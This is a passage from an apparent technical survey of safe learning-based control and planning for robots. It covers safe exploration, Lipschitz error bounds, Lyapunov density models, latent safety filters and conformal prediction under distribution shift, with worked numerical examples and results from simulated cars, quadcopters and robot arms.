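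### Systems with random disturbances

A control that is safe on one flight can be dangerous on the next because of a gust of wind. In *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics*, Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli (2025) therefore learn the probability that a control keeps the system in a safe region, and the probability that the system ends in a region from which the experimenter can reset it for another run.

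The method starts with at least one control known to be safe and one known to allow a reset. It runs a control many times, estimates the distribution of states, and fits smooth models to the probabilities of safety and of reset. It then considers only controls whose lower limits on both probabilities are above a required level, and tests the one with the most uncertain prediction. Brogat-Motte and colleagues prove that if the distribution of states varies smoothly enough and each control is run often enough, then with high probability every tested control meets the requirements and the learned model is accurate for all the controls the method certifies.

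In one simulation, a vehicle moved in a square area with strong random disturbances near one point. After 1,000 rounds, the researchers measured how well the model predicted the safety of randomly chosen controls.

| Required probability of safety and reset | Mean squared error of predicted safety |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.701 |
| 70% | 0.522 |
| 50% | 0.374 |
| No requirement | 0.002 |

A model that always predicted a 50% chance of safety would have an error of at most 0.25, so the first three models were worse than an uninformed guess. This is probably because this kind of model predicts a value near zero where it has no data. With strict requirements, the method explored few controls, and the model treated most of the others as unsafe when many were safe. Such mistakes rule out usable controls but don't cause accidents. The accuracy guarantee doesn't apply to these controls because the method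 has not certified them.

Safety is defined separately for each moment, so a 90% requirement means that at least 90% of runs must be in the safe region at any given moment. If a different 10% of runs were outside the region at each of ten moments, the control would meet this requirement even though every run was unsafe at some point. The lower limits depend on norm limits for the two probability functions. Brogat-Motte and colleagues suggest choosing generous norm limits when the true norms are unknown, which keeps the method safe but slows exploration.

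### Keeping every model that fits the data

In *Safely Learning Dynamical Systems*, Ahmadi, Chaudhry and colleagues (2024) use a set of models that they assume contains the true one, rather than a single best model. They start the system only in states that are safe under every model in the set, observe what happens, and discard the models that the observation contradicts. As the set shrinks, more starting states are safe under all the remaining models.

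In one example, two states must both stay between 1 and 3. The next state is Ax, and the engineer knows only that the diagonal entries of A are between 1 and 2 and the others between 0 and 1. In the worst case, the first state becomes 2x₁ + x₂, which is at most 3 only if both states are 1. The safe set is therefore the single point (1, 1).

The system moves from (1, 1) to (1, 2). The first row of A adds up to 1, so it must be (1, 0). The second row adds up to 2, so it must be (s, 2 − s) for some s between 0 and 1. Every remaining model is now safe from any state with x₂ at most 1.5 and x₁ + x₂ at most 3. If the engineer next starts the system at (2, 1), x₂ becomes 2 + s, which is safe for every possible s. The reading is 3, so s = 1, and the engineer knows A exactly. A plan fixed before the first measurement could not have done this, because it could have used only (1, 1).

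For linear systems with exact measurements, Ahmadi and colleagues give an algorithm that either finds the true matrix or proves that no safe sequence of measurements can. It solves a series of linear programs, which are optimisation problems that computers handle quickly, and needs at most as many measurements as there are state variables. In 100 random examples with four state variables, it found the matrix after four measurements every time. When starting states had different costs, choosing each one based on earlier results also lowered the average cost compared with choosing them all in advance.

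The approach also extends to bounded noise and disturbances, and to systems with a linear part and a nonlinear part of limited size. With noise, many models may remain in the set after an observation, but the safety guarantee still covers all of them.

The guarantee depends on the initial set containing the true system, much as the Gaussian process bounds depend on the kernel and the norm. Here, though, a measurement can sometimes show that this assumption is false. Before the test at (2, 1), every remaining model predicts a first state of exactly 2 and a second between 2 and 3. Any other result would prove that the initial set did not contain the true system, but by then the system might already have left the safe region.

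## Robots that plan only where their model can be trusted

Safe exploration enlarges a dataset gradually, but a robot planner often has to use a fixed one. Searching for a good plan can then make distribution shift worse. The planner compares many sequences of inputs and picks the one with the lowest predicted cost. A sequence's predicted cost may be low because the plan is good or because the model underestimates its cost. Large underestimates are most common where data are sparse.

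Suppose one plan stays near the training data, where the model correctly predicts a cost of 10. The other plans go far from the data. Each has a true cost of 15, but the model's predictions of those costs have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 5.

| Unfamiliar plans compared | Chance that one looks cheaper than 10 | Average lowest predicted cost | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|
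| 1 | 16% | 15.0 | 15 |
| 10 | 82% | 7.3 | 15 |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 2.5 | 15 |

The model is right on average about unfamiliar plans, but the search picks the ones the model overrates most. A more thorough search is therefore more likely to pick a bad plan.

In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) measured this effect in published world models, which compress camera images into a list of numbers and predict how those numbers change. The planner sampled 300 input sequences, kept the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, and sampled new ones around them. In one task, a simulated agent had to go through a door in a wall. The plan worked in 56% of problems after 11 rounds of search but in only 39% after 30 rounds, even though the predicted cost had kept falling. On average, 85% of the difference in predicted cost between two candidate plans carried over to their true costs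 at round 10, compared with 44% at round 20.

In seven of the 13 combinations of model, task and planner tested, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. Planning again partway through can hide these failures. On the wall task, stopping each search after 10 rounds and allowing a second plan raised success to 88%.

### An error bound that grows with distance

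An early method for keeping plans near the data comes from *Planning with Learned Dynamics* (Knuth, Chou and colleagues, 2020). The model's error is itself a function of the state and input, so it has a Lipschitz constant L. If the engineer knows the error at one training point, then at any other point

error ≤ error at the training point + L × distance between the points

With an error of 0.01 at the training point and L = 0.5, the error is at most 0.035 at a distance of 0.05, and at most 0.51 at a distance of 1. The pendulum bound of 2 per radian worked the same way, but that constant came from physics. Knuth and colleagues estimate L from samples:

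1. Draw many pairs of points, divide the change in error between each pair by the distance between them, and keep the largest result.
2. Repeat this to get a collection of largest slopes.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution, which describes maxima that have a finite upper limit, and check the fit with a statistical test.
4. Take the fitted upper limit and add a margin, so that the estimate is at least as large as L with a chosen probability.

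For a simulated quadrotor (a drone with four rotors), the fitted limit was 0.205 and the margin was 0.011, so L was about 0.216.

### Planning inside the trusted domain

The method first discards training points where the model's error is unusually large. The trusted domain is every state and input within a distance r of a remaining training point. If the largest error at those points is e, the error anywhere in the domain is at most

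ε = e + L × r

With e = 0.01, L = 0.5 and r = 0.1, ε is 0.06, so after one step the robot may be up to 0.06 from where the model predicted. The plan has to stay within 0.1 − 0.06 = 0.04 of a training point to ensure that the robot remains in the domain. Doubling r to 0.2 raises this allowance to 0.09, but ε also rises, to 0.11, so the robot has to keep further from obstacles. If L is 1 or more, ε grows at least as fast as r, so no value of r leaves any allowance and the method reports failure.

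The planner builds a tree of possible paths by trying random inputs. It keeps a step only if the state and input are close enough to a training point, no obstacle lies within ε of the predicted state, and the robot can correct its deviation at the next step. The controller makes this correction by measuring the real state and calculating an input that should lead exactly to the next planned state according to the model. The model can be wrong by up to ε, so the robot arrives within ε of that state.

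Each correction removes the old deviation before a new one arises, so errors do not accumulate, however long the plan is. But this requires at least as many inputs as state variables, so it does not work for a pendulum with one motor, which has two state variables.

Knuth and colleagues compared their planner with one that used the same kind of search without the checks. The table shows the largest distance between plan and simulated motion over 70 problems for the test system, 100 for the quadrotor and 25 for the arm.

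| System | Training points | Limit ε | Planned in the trusted domain | Ordinary planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test system with two states | 9,000 | 0.215 | 0.199 | 15.2 |
| Quadrotor with six states | 9 million | 0.134 | about 0.01 | 153 |
| Robot arm with seven joints | 2,475 | 0.111 | 0.038 | 1.27 |

The method needed both the trusted domain and feedback. When the test system ran its planned inputs without corrections, it drifted out of the domain and diverged, with an average deviation of 12.8. On the ordinary planner's quadrotor paths, corrections raised the average deviation from 4.3 to 10.6, because the controller calculated them from a model that was wrong along those paths.

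In tests with obstacles, the quadrotor followed 500 plans and the arm followed 20, all without a collision. The arm's largest deviation from its plan was 0.107, close to the limit ε of 0.111. Its collision check sampled only some of the positions within ε of the plan, so it could not guarantee that the rest were clear.

### What the probability covers

The method needs valid estimates of three Lipschitz constants, one for the model's error and two for how quickly the learned model itself changes. Knuth and colleagues set the probability that each estimate is valid at 97.5%. If the samples are independent, the probability that all three are valid is 0.975³, or about 93%.

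The 93% probability applies to the estimates, which the engineer makes once. If they are valid, every plan is safe for any length of time. If one is too low, many plans may be unsafe at once, so the figure does not mean that about 7 plans in 100 will fail.

The probability is also exact only as the number of pairs in each batch approaches infinity. With a finite sample, the error could have a steep spike between the sampled points. *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) points out that nobody can estimate an upper bound on a Lipschitz constant without sampling every point, because the constant is a maximum over the whole space. The extreme-value method avoids the need to sample every point by assuming that the largest slopes follow a regular pattern up to their limit. Passing the statistical test is weak evidence for that assumption, especially for the arm,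 where only 275 samples had to represent 14 dimensions of state and input.

Engineers still use this kind of estimate. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) suggests it for existing datasets, while calling the Lipschitz constant "critical prior knowledge".

Noise makes the original estimate useless because two readings from the same state and input can differ, which makes the slope between them infinite. In *Statistical Safety and Robustness Guarantees for Feedback Motion Planning*, Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2022) instead train a second network to predict the largest error at each state and input. They use extreme-value theory to estimate how far real errors can exceed that prediction, and add the excess to the predicted limit. The method requires the noise to be bounded.

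The 2022 method also works for many robots with fewer inputs than states. *Model Error Propagation via Learned Contraction Metrics for Safe Feedback Motion Planning* (2021) had already done this for robots without noise. The 2022 controller shrinks deviations gradually instead of removing them in one step. In the simplest case, if deviations shrink at a rate λ and model error adds at most w per second, the deviation settles at no more than w/λ. With λ = 2 per second and w = 0.1 metres per second, this is 5 centimetres. The researchers tested the method on a simulated quadrotor with ten states and on two real robots, a small quadrotor and a wheeled vehicle. Planners that ignored noise and model error were unsafe.

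### The cost of coverage

A tight bound requires closely spaced training points, and their number grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A grid of spacing 0.1 on the unit cube has about 100 points in two dimensions and a trillion in twelve. Halving the spacing multiplies the number of points by 4 in two dimensions and by 4,096 in twelve.

The simulated quadrotor has six state variables and six inputs. Its 9 million training points cover this 12-dimensional space sparsely, since a grid with that many points would have fewer than four values per dimension. The bound was still useful because L was only 0.216, which allows an ε of 0.134 even if the nearest training point is 0.6 away. L may be small partly because Knuth and colleagues gave the model the correct form, in which the next state equals the present state plus a term proportional to the inputs. The network had to learn only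 how that term depends on the state.

Estimating L also becomes harder in high dimensions. In a worst-case result from *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (2019), the chance that n random samples miss the true constant by more than a tolerance δ is at most

3 exp(−nκδ^(2d−1))

where d is the number of dimensions and κ is a constant that depends on d. To keep this probability the same while halving δ, an engineer needs 8 times as many samples in two dimensions and about 8 million times as many in twelve.

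Covering only the paths that matter takes less data. For the robot arm, Knuth and colleagues recorded an expert's movements and added small random variations around them. A few thousand points were enough, but the trusted domain covered only the area near those movements.

### Familiar steps that lead to a dead end

A planner could also try to avoid unfamiliar states by requiring each step to have a high density, meaning that similar states and inputs are common in the data. In *Lyapunov Density Models*, Kang, Gradu and colleagues (2022) show that this can fail even if the planner has the exact density and an exact model of the system.

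In one version of the example, a robot starts at position 0 on a line. Half of the recorded runs go left to −10 and stay there. The other half go right to 10, where the operator tries one of 100 different actions at random. Each move along the way makes up 1/22 of the data, and so does staying at −10. Each of the 100 actions at position 10 makes up only 1/2,200.

Suppose the planner gets a reward for moving right and may use only actions that make up at least 1/22 of the data. Looking ten steps ahead, it finds ten familiar moves to the right. After the first move, the only familiar action at each position is to continue right, until the planner reaches position 10, where no action is familiar. Looking further ahead would solve this case, but the dead end could also be further away.

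A Lyapunov density model scores each action by the lowest density that the system will meet if it takes that action and then follows the best possible path:

G(s, a) = min over future actions of [max over time of −log P(s, a)]

Here s is the state, a is the action, and P is the density of the data. A lower G is better. Stepping left first gives a G of log 22, or 3.1, and stepping right first gives a G of log 2,200, or 7.7, although both steps are equally common in the data.

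To calculate G, the method starts with G = −log P and repeatedly updates every state and action:

G(s, a) ← max{−log P(s, a), lowest G available at the next state}

Each pass carries the warning about a dead end one step back. In the example, the high score at position 10 reaches the first step right after ten passes. (The name comes from Lyapunov functions, with which engineers prove that a system can be kept near a resting state.)

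If G is correct and the planner takes only actions that score at most −log c, another such action is always available, so the system can stay at densities of at least c forever. In practice, neural networks learn both P and G, and their errors weaken this guarantee. A discount factor below 1 also weakens it, because distant dead ends then count for less. With a discount of 0.9 per step and no other error, a threshold of c = 0.01 guarantees a density of only about 0.000002 after ten steps.

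Kang and colleagues tested the method on a simulated one-legged hopper, a lunar lander and a virtual diabetes patient. With the best threshold for each method, their planner performed better on all three than unconstrained planners and planners constrained by density alone or by disagreement between networks. The comparison favoured their planner, because every planner looked only one step ahead and only theirs had a constraint that accounted for later steps. For the hopper and the lander, they also assigned a low density by hand to recorded states where a run had ended early, so the score used some knowledge of failures as well as the density of the data.

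How data are collected matters as much as how much there is. In another of their examples, the system spirals outwards unless a controller stabilises it. When the data came from random inputs, the system could stay where data were dense only within a tiny region, even though the data covered every state evenly. When the data came from a noisy stabilising controller, it could stay within most of the high-density region.

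The guarantee limits how rare the states and actions can be, but not the model's error on them. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that a model can be inaccurate on familiar data. Knuth and colleagues' bound does limit the error, but calculating it requires L.

### Plans that only look familiar

Reinforcement learning from fixed data often uses a softer constraint. Methods such as MOPO and MOReL, both from 2020, penalise plans that enter regions where the model is uncertain, which is commonly measured by how much several networks disagree. In the example with 100 unfamiliar plans, adding a penalty of 15 to each would raise the lowest predicted cost among them from 2.5 to 17.5 on average, and the planner would almost always choose the familiar plan.

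In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) combine this measure with look-ahead like that of a Lyapunov density model. Their filter treats any prediction with too much disagreement as a failure, calculates which actions would lead to one, and overrides them in advance. When a simulated robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three, the filter reduced failures from 41% to 20%, while a simpler filter that covered only recorded kinds of failure reduced them to 30%. Seo and colleagues also replayed 50 recorded runs in which a real arm had toppled a Jenga tower, and their filter prevented more of the collapses than the simpler one.

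Seo and colleagues set the disagreement threshold so that the filter rarely classifies familiar situations as unfamiliar. This does not bound how often it classifies unfamiliar situations as familiar, which is the more dangerous error, and they do not claim a guarantee for the whole system.

Their work also shows why checking predicted states is not enough. One world model had no training data on a car entering a certain obstacle. When an imagined path entered it, the model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place, a state that closely resembled the training data. In a test where the data contained no failures, a filter based on the density of predicted states recognised only 56% of unsafe states. Including the action raised this to 87%, and using disagreement between networks raised it to 95%.

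Tian and colleagues found the same weakness in planners. The distance from the last predicted state to the nearest training data was no better than chance at distinguishing failed plans from successful ones. On the wall task, the main cause of failure was a contradiction in the data rather than a lack of data. The agent moved twice as far in the recorded images as in the recorded positions. The model learned both rates, and the planner exploited the mismatch.

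The researchers tried several remedies on that task:

| Remedy | Plans that reached the goal |
|---|---|
| None | 39% |
| Limit inputs to the range in the data | 52% |
| Penalise disagreement between five networks | 61% |
| Check that predicted movements match the inputs | 76% |
| Retrain the model on corrected positions | 82% |

The fourth remedy uses a small network to estimate the total input needed to get from one predicted state to the next. If this estimate differs from the planned input, the plan gets a penalty. In tests, the check added at most 3.1% to planning time. But it lowered the success rate in five of the seven settings where planners rarely went on to fail a problem they had already solved, in one case from 67% to 52%.

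*Lyapunov density models* have also found use in later work on fixed data, including *Lyapunov-Guided Self-Alignment* (2026), which uses them to filter imagined paths.

### When the robot needs to leave the data

Staying near the data can prevent a robot from doing its job. With a strict threshold, the hopper of Kang and colleagues stayed near its data by standing still, which didn't accomplish the task, and with a loose threshold it fell over. In the block task of Seo and colleagues, the filter raised the share of unfinished runs from 1% to 8%. A version with a cruder measure of uncertainty failed slightly less often (18%) but left 28% of runs unfinished.

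The risk of restricting a robot to plans where its model can be trusted depends on what happens when it finds no such plan. A robot arm can usually stop and wait for help, but a pilot in a stall cannot, and repeating the recorded behaviour may be the most dangerous choice. Familiar states can also be unsafe if the data include crashes, so the robot needs a separate safety limit as well as a limit on data density.

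Some refusals come from the way a filter represents the situation. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) study filters that group similar situations and actions into cells and make one decision per cell. To accept no recorded unsafe action, such a filter must refuse every action in any cell that contains one. If 200 of 1,000 safe actions are in such cells, the filter must refuse at least 20% of the safe actions. In a navigation task, they reduced this overlap between safe and unsafe actions by training a separate image encoder to distinguish them. The resulting filter refused fewer safe actions than two other designs, and the robot reached more goals.

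Better knowledge of the system can also extend the trusted domain without new data, if it justifies a smaller L, the bound on how fast the model's error grows with distance from a training point. If a task can tolerate an error of 0.2 and the error at the nearest training point is 0.01, the robot can move up to 0.38 from that point when L is 0.5, and up to 3.8 when L is 0.05. A rule based only on the density of the training data would set the same limit in both cases.

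Another option is to collect data along the paths the planner chooses. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) retrains a world model on corrected versions of these paths, which enlarges the region where its predictions are reliable. This is easy in a simulator but can be dangerous on a real robot, because the first plans the robot tries are the ones most likely to exploit the model's errors. A robot that must leave the region its data cover needs an error bound that holds there, which conformal prediction can provide under some conditions.

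## A simulated car and quadcopter sent beyond their training data

Conformal prediction turns a model's errors on held-out data into an error bound. It assumes nothing about the form of the model or the shape of the error distribution. If an engineer has 99 held-out errors and accepts a 10% chance that the bound will fail, the bound is the 90th smallest error.

A counting argument shows why this works. If the next error comes from the same source as the other 99, it is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 when all of them are sorted together. It stays within the bound if its rank is 90 or lower, which has a probability of 90%. With n held-out errors and a miss rate of α, the bound is the error with rank

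(n + 1)(1 − α)

rounded up. With eight errors and a 10% miss rate, the rank is 9, but there is no ninth error, so the bound is infinite.

The 90% probability is an average over many sets of held-out errors and many new cases. The true probability varies from one set of 99 errors to another, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points around 90%. The bound can also fail at every rare state while holding at nearly all common ones.

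### Why a controller breaks the assumption

The counting argument requires the held-out cases (the calibration set) and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning every order of their errors is equally likely. Independent samples from one distribution meet this condition. For the pendulum model fitted on small swings, 99 held-out errors would give a bound of about 0.001. That bound would be correct for further small swings, but the model's error at 2 radians is 1.1.

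A new controller can break exchangeability by moving the system to different states. Successive states also depend on each other, so a large error at one step makes a large error at the next more likely. Other road users can cause a shift too. *When Environments Shift* (2026) lists changes in traffic density, visibility and social norms as reasons a planner cannot simply reuse calibration data from training.

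### Giving nearby errors more weight

Weighted conformal prediction gives each calibration error a weight, so that the most relevant ones count most. The new case also has a weight. Its error is unknown, so the method treats it as infinite. After scaling the weights to add up to 1, the engineer goes through the errors from smallest to largest and stops when the accumulated weight reaches 1 − α. According to *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022), the resulting bound holds with probability at least

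1 − α − sum of w(i) × D(i)

Here w(i) is the scaled weight of calibration error i, and D(i) is the total variation distance between the joint distribution of all the errors and the same distribution with error i and the new error swapped. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. If the cases are exchangeable, every D(i) is 0 and the full guarantee holds. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) requires that the weights be fixed in advance and that none exceed the weight of the new case.

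*Safety Beyond the Training Data* (Srinivasan, Leeman and Chou, 2026) uses this result to let a robot leave its trusted domain temporarily. A calibration point at distance d from a planned state and input gets the weight ρ^d before scaling, where ρ is at most 1, and the new case gets a weight of 1. Suppose ρ is 0.5, the miss rate is 10%, and all 100 calibration points are equally far from the planned state and input.

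| Distance d | Weight of each point | Calibration points' share of total weight | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99.0% | 91st smallest error |
| 1 | 0.5 | 98.0% | 92nd smallest |
| 2 | 0.25 | 96.2% | 94th smallest |
| 3 | 0.125 | 92.6% | 98th smallest |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 86.2% | Infinite |

At d = 4, the accumulated weight never reaches 90%, so the method gives no finite bound. The lack of a finite bound is a useful warning, but it occurs only if ρ is small enough. For the car, Srinivasan and colleagues set ρ to 0.97, with 10,000 calibration points in most experiments and a miss rate of 1 in 150 per step. With these settings, the bound would become infinite only if all the points were about 138 units away, but opposite corners of the sampled region are about 37 units apart. A point 37 units away still keeps about a third of its full weight. Gaussian process bounds widen with distance from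 the data, but here the weights alone hardly widen the car's bound.

### From an error bound to a tube

Srinivasan and colleagues train one neural network to predict the next state and a second to predict the shape of the first network's error at each state and input. This shape is a covariance matrix Σ, and the score of an error e is

√(eᵀ Σ⁻¹ e)

The conformal threshold on this score defines an ellipsoid around the predicted state. If the second network predicts errors twice as large forwards as sideways, the ellipsoid is twice as long as it is wide. The threshold sets the ellipsoid's size so that it contains the required share of the weighted calibration errors.

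The formula scores every calibration error with the matrix for the planned state, so the size that the second network predicts cancels out. If the network predicted errors twice as large in every direction, every score would halve and the ellipsoid would stay the same. The ellipsoid gets its shape from the network's prediction and its size from the calibration errors and their weights.

The planner combines these ellipsoids into a reachable tube, a set around the planned path that should contain every state the robot might reach. It uses system level synthesis to choose the path and the feedback together. The deviation at each step is the sum of what remains of all earlier errors after feedback. If each step adds an error of at most 5 centimetres and feedback halves the existing deviation at every step, the tube extends 5 centimetres on either side of the path after one step, 7.5 after two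 and 8.75 after three, and never more than 10.

The planner also tightens each safety constraint. If safety requires g(x) ≤ 0, the planned state z must satisfy

g(z) + largest increase in g within the tube ≤ 0

In the example, the planned path must stay up to 10 centimetres further from an obstacle than the robot must. Li and colleagues used a tube of fixed width for linear systems. Here the ellipsoids change with the planned state and input, and the planner's objective penalises a larger tube, so the planner can choose a path with less uncertainty.

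The method is a form of model predictive control that adds the latest observed error to the calibration set before each new plan. To save time, the planner runs only one round of optimisation per step and leaves out the allowance for the error from approximating the model as linear around the planned path. Srinivasan and colleagues say this error is small in practice, but their theorem does not strictly cover tubes computed without the allowance.

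### The car and the quadcopter

All the tests were simulations. The car had four state variables (two for position, plus heading and speed), and its inputs were steering rate and acceleration. It had to avoid a round obstacle with a radius of one metre. The quadcopter, with 12 state variables, had to fly around a sphere with a radius of 0.8 metres.

Srinivasan and colleagues compared their method with ordinary model predictive control, which treats the learned model as exact. They also compared it with a method that used conformal prediction with a ball instead of the learned ellipsoid, so its bound was the same in every direction.

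For the main test beyond the training data, the researchers left a band four metres wide around the obstacle out of the car's data. Inside the band, they changed the car's acceleration and added a force that steered it towards the obstacle. The start and goal were on opposite sides of the band, so every route crossed it. For the quadcopter, they left out everything within a metre of the sphere's centre and added a downward acceleration there.

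| | Ordinary planner | Ball | Learned ellipsoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car within its data, successful runs | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Car crossing the band, successful runs | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Car crossing the band, average closest distance to obstacle | 1.32 m | 1.38 m | 1.46 m |
| Quadcopter, successful runs | 4 of 10 | No result | 8 of 10 |
| Quadcopter, computing time per step | 63 ms | No result | 222 ms |

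The ellipsoid planner did better in the band because it kept a greater distance, not because its predictions were better. All three planners had nearly the same average one-step error there, between 0.0192 and 0.0195. Ten runs are too few to show that a planner with no failures is safer than one with two.

The quadcopter results show a larger difference. One of the ellipsoid planner's two failures was a numerical problem that did not cause a collision. After the other, the researchers suggested that the tube may need to widen faster. The shift was small, since the added acceleration outside the sphere was at most 0.16 metres per second squared, less than 2% of gravity. The planner took more than 200 milliseconds to compute each plan, over four times the simulation's 50-millisecond time step, so it would have to run faster to control a real quadcopter at that rate.

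In another test with the car, the training data came only from places at least six metres to either side of the obstacle, and the whole run took place between them. When the car first entered this unfamiliar region, where the bound was most needed, the bound failed because the prediction errors were outside the ellipsoids. They gradually came back inside as the car added its own errors to the calibration set. The car still reached its goal reliably.

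The method adapted faster when it started with fewer calibration points from the familiar region. If all points had equal weight, the threshold would reach the new, larger errors after 15 observations with 2,250 initial points and after 28 with 4,250. With 10,000, it would take 67.

The planner can also avoid unfamiliar states when another route exists. In one test, Srinivasan and colleagues left a circular region out of the training data but put no obstacle in it. Penalizing distance from the calibration data made the car take a longer path, mostly around the circle, and cut the average prediction error from 0.028 to 0.003.

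### What the guarantee requires

The theorem bounds the probability of a miss anywhere in a plan by adding up the probabilities at each step. With 15 steps and a miss rate of 1 in 150 at each, the total is 10%, before any allowance for distribution shift. When the robot replans, only the first step of each plan counts, but these probabilities also add up. After 150 plans, or 7.5 seconds of quadcopter flight, they reach 100%, so the theorem guarantees nothing. The true risk may be much lower, because adding probabilities ignores overlap between misses.

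The allowance for shift is harder to assess because it depends on error distributions in places where nobody has measured them. Srinivasan and colleagues assume that the total variation distance between the error distributions at two points is at most ε times the distance between the points. If ε is 0.01 and the calibration points are 3 units away, their theorem lowers the guaranteed probability by about 0.06 at each step. Over 15 steps that comes to 0.9, which reduces the 90% guarantee to zero. The theorem also subtracts an amount that grows with the width of the tube. The researchers estimate ε for an artificial example with known distributions, but not for the car or the quadcopter. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) reports that such quantities are hard to evaluate, especially in high dimensions, and that this has held back the use of conformal prediction under distribution shift.

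The paper's own test breaks the assumption of gradual change, because the added steering force starts abruptly at the edge of the band. The assumption is also hard to reconcile with the noiseless systems the theorem covers, which have one fixed model error at each state and input. Two different fixed numbers have a total variation distance of 1, however close they are, so the distance cannot shrink gradually as the states and inputs approach each other. The assumption makes sense only if something, such as an unmeasured variable, makes the errors random.

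The theorem also requires the calibration data to be independent of the states the robot visits. But the planner uses the calibrated bound to choose those states, and this choice determines the weights, which should be fixed in advance. Because the planner selects for narrow tubes, it tends to pick plans where the bound is too small, much as a planner that minimises predicted cost picks plans whose cost the model underestimates. Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge that errors added during a run may break independence. They argue that their result is sufficient when the original calibration set is large, although a large set also adapts slowly.

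### Assuming a limit on the shift

Another approach is to assume a limit on how much the real system differs from the simulator. In *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift*, Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh (2024) call this limit τ and measure the difference as the total variation distance between the simulator's and the real system's trajectory distributions. A shift within the limit can raise the miss rate by at most τ, so to guarantee 80% coverage with τ = 0.15, the engineer calibrates for about 95% in the simulator. If τ is 0.2 or more, no finite bound can guarantee 80%.

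The network predicts a whole trajectory at once, and each trajectory is scored by its largest scaled error over all states and times. One bound therefore covers every step, without adding up the failure probabilities of separate bounds. For a quadcopter with 12 state variables and 100 time steps, 20,000 calibration trajectories were enough to guarantee 99.99% coverage when there was no shift. An earlier method that bounded each of the 1,200 predicted numbers separately would have needed at least 24 million.

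Hashemi and colleagues get a reachable tube by calculating every trajectory the network can predict from a set of starting states, then widening the result by the error bound. They tested the bound by increasing the noise in simulated systems. The second system in the table is an unstable oscillator with two state variables.

| System | Limit τ | Actual shift | Guaranteed coverage | Coverage with correction | Coverage without correction |
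|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 0.15 | 0.145 | 80% | 88.6% | 70.9% |
| Quadcopter | 0.25 | 0.240 | 70% | 80.5% | 49.6% |
| Oscillator | 0.225 | 0.209 | 77% | 95.9% | 55.7% |

The correction was necessary for the error bound in all three cases. The quadcopter's full tube contained every test trajectory even without the correction, though, because calculating the tube adds a further margin.

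The researchers created the shift themselves and measured it with 300,000 trajectories. An engineer with that many trajectories from the real system could calibrate on them directly and would not need a limit on the shift. The method suits moderate changes, such as somewhat stronger noise. If a robot enters a region where its errors are unlike any in the simulator, the distance can be close to 1, and no useful guarantee is possible.

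Lin, Dutta and colleagues ran into this problem in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025), when they tried to predict collisions for two simulated cars. One had missing or noisy distance readings, and the other encountered more traffic than in training. The estimated shift was over 0.1 in every setting, so the limited-shift method could not give the 90% guarantee they wanted.

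They used adaptive conformal prediction instead, which makes no assumption about the distribution. It changes the miss rate α used for calibration after every step:

new α = old α + 0.005 × (0.1 − miss)

where "miss" is 1 if the last bound failed and 0 if it held. Each failure widens the next bound, and nine successes are needed to cancel its effect on α. The guarantee is that the average miss rate over T steps is within 181/T of 10%. That is within one percentage point after 18,100 steps, but after 200 steps, the longest run of the first car, it allows almost any miss rate. A good long-run average also permits a series of failures at one dangerous corner.

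In the test with five missing distance readings, the adaptive method warned of 56% of collisions, the same as ordinary conformal prediction. Adding prediction models retrained on the largest errors raised this to 94%, though the share of alarms that were correct fell from 92% to 76%. The improvement therefore came from new data about the changed conditions.

### Detecting unfamiliar states while a robot runs

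A run-time detector checks whether the current situation resembles the training data. If the situation does not, the robot can stop or switch to a safer action. According to *WAtcher* (2026), most monitors for robots detect failures during or after an action, though some assess a proposed action beforehand.

The detector scores how unfamiliar a case is, for example by its distance to the nearest training examples or by the disagreement between several networks. Conformal prediction can set the threshold so that the detector rejects, for example, at most 10% of new familiar cases on average. As with Seo and colleagues' filter, this limits false alarms but not missed detections.

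A system can also remain safe when it moves in unfamiliar ways. When Lin and colleagues changed the mass of a pole that a simulated cart had to balance, many of the resulting movements were very unlike the training data, but the controller still kept the pole up. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend predicting safety violations directly.

A failure is more dangerous when an unfamiliar input looks familiar. In *Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling*, Yu, Li and colleagues (June 2026) found that this can happen when a model responds too weakly to its inputs. They trained a world model on images of a simulated car driving around an obstacle, using only runs without a collision. The data contained many states near the obstacle but little variation in steering there, because most other steering choices would have caused a crash. The model learned that steering has little effect near the obstacle,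 although in the simulator the same steering input turns the car equally fast everywhere. Insulin records have a similar gap, because patients rarely depart from their usual doses.

If a driver steers towards the obstacle, the model predicts almost the same next state as it does for the safe steering in the training data. A detector applied to this prediction does not flag it as unusual, even though it is badly wrong.

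### How large the hidden error can get

Yu and colleagues derive a condition for this failure. Let d be the difference between a new input and a recorded one at the same state. Suppose the true next state changes by at least m × d, while the model's prediction changes by at most L × d, where L is smaller than m. If the model's error at the recorded input is e, its error at the new input is at least

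(m − L)d − e

The detector's score rises by at most K × L × d, where K limits how fast the score can change with the predicted state. If the recorded input scored γ below the threshold, the detector accepts every new input within a distance d = γ/(KL) of it.

If m = 1, K = 1, γ = 0.1, e = 0.01 and L = 0.1, the detector accepts any input up to d = 1, where the model's error is at least 0.89. If L is 0.8 instead, the detector is certain to accept inputs only up to d = 0.125, where the guaranteed minimum error is 0.015. A more responsive model therefore lowers the guaranteed minimum error and makes the detector more sensitive.

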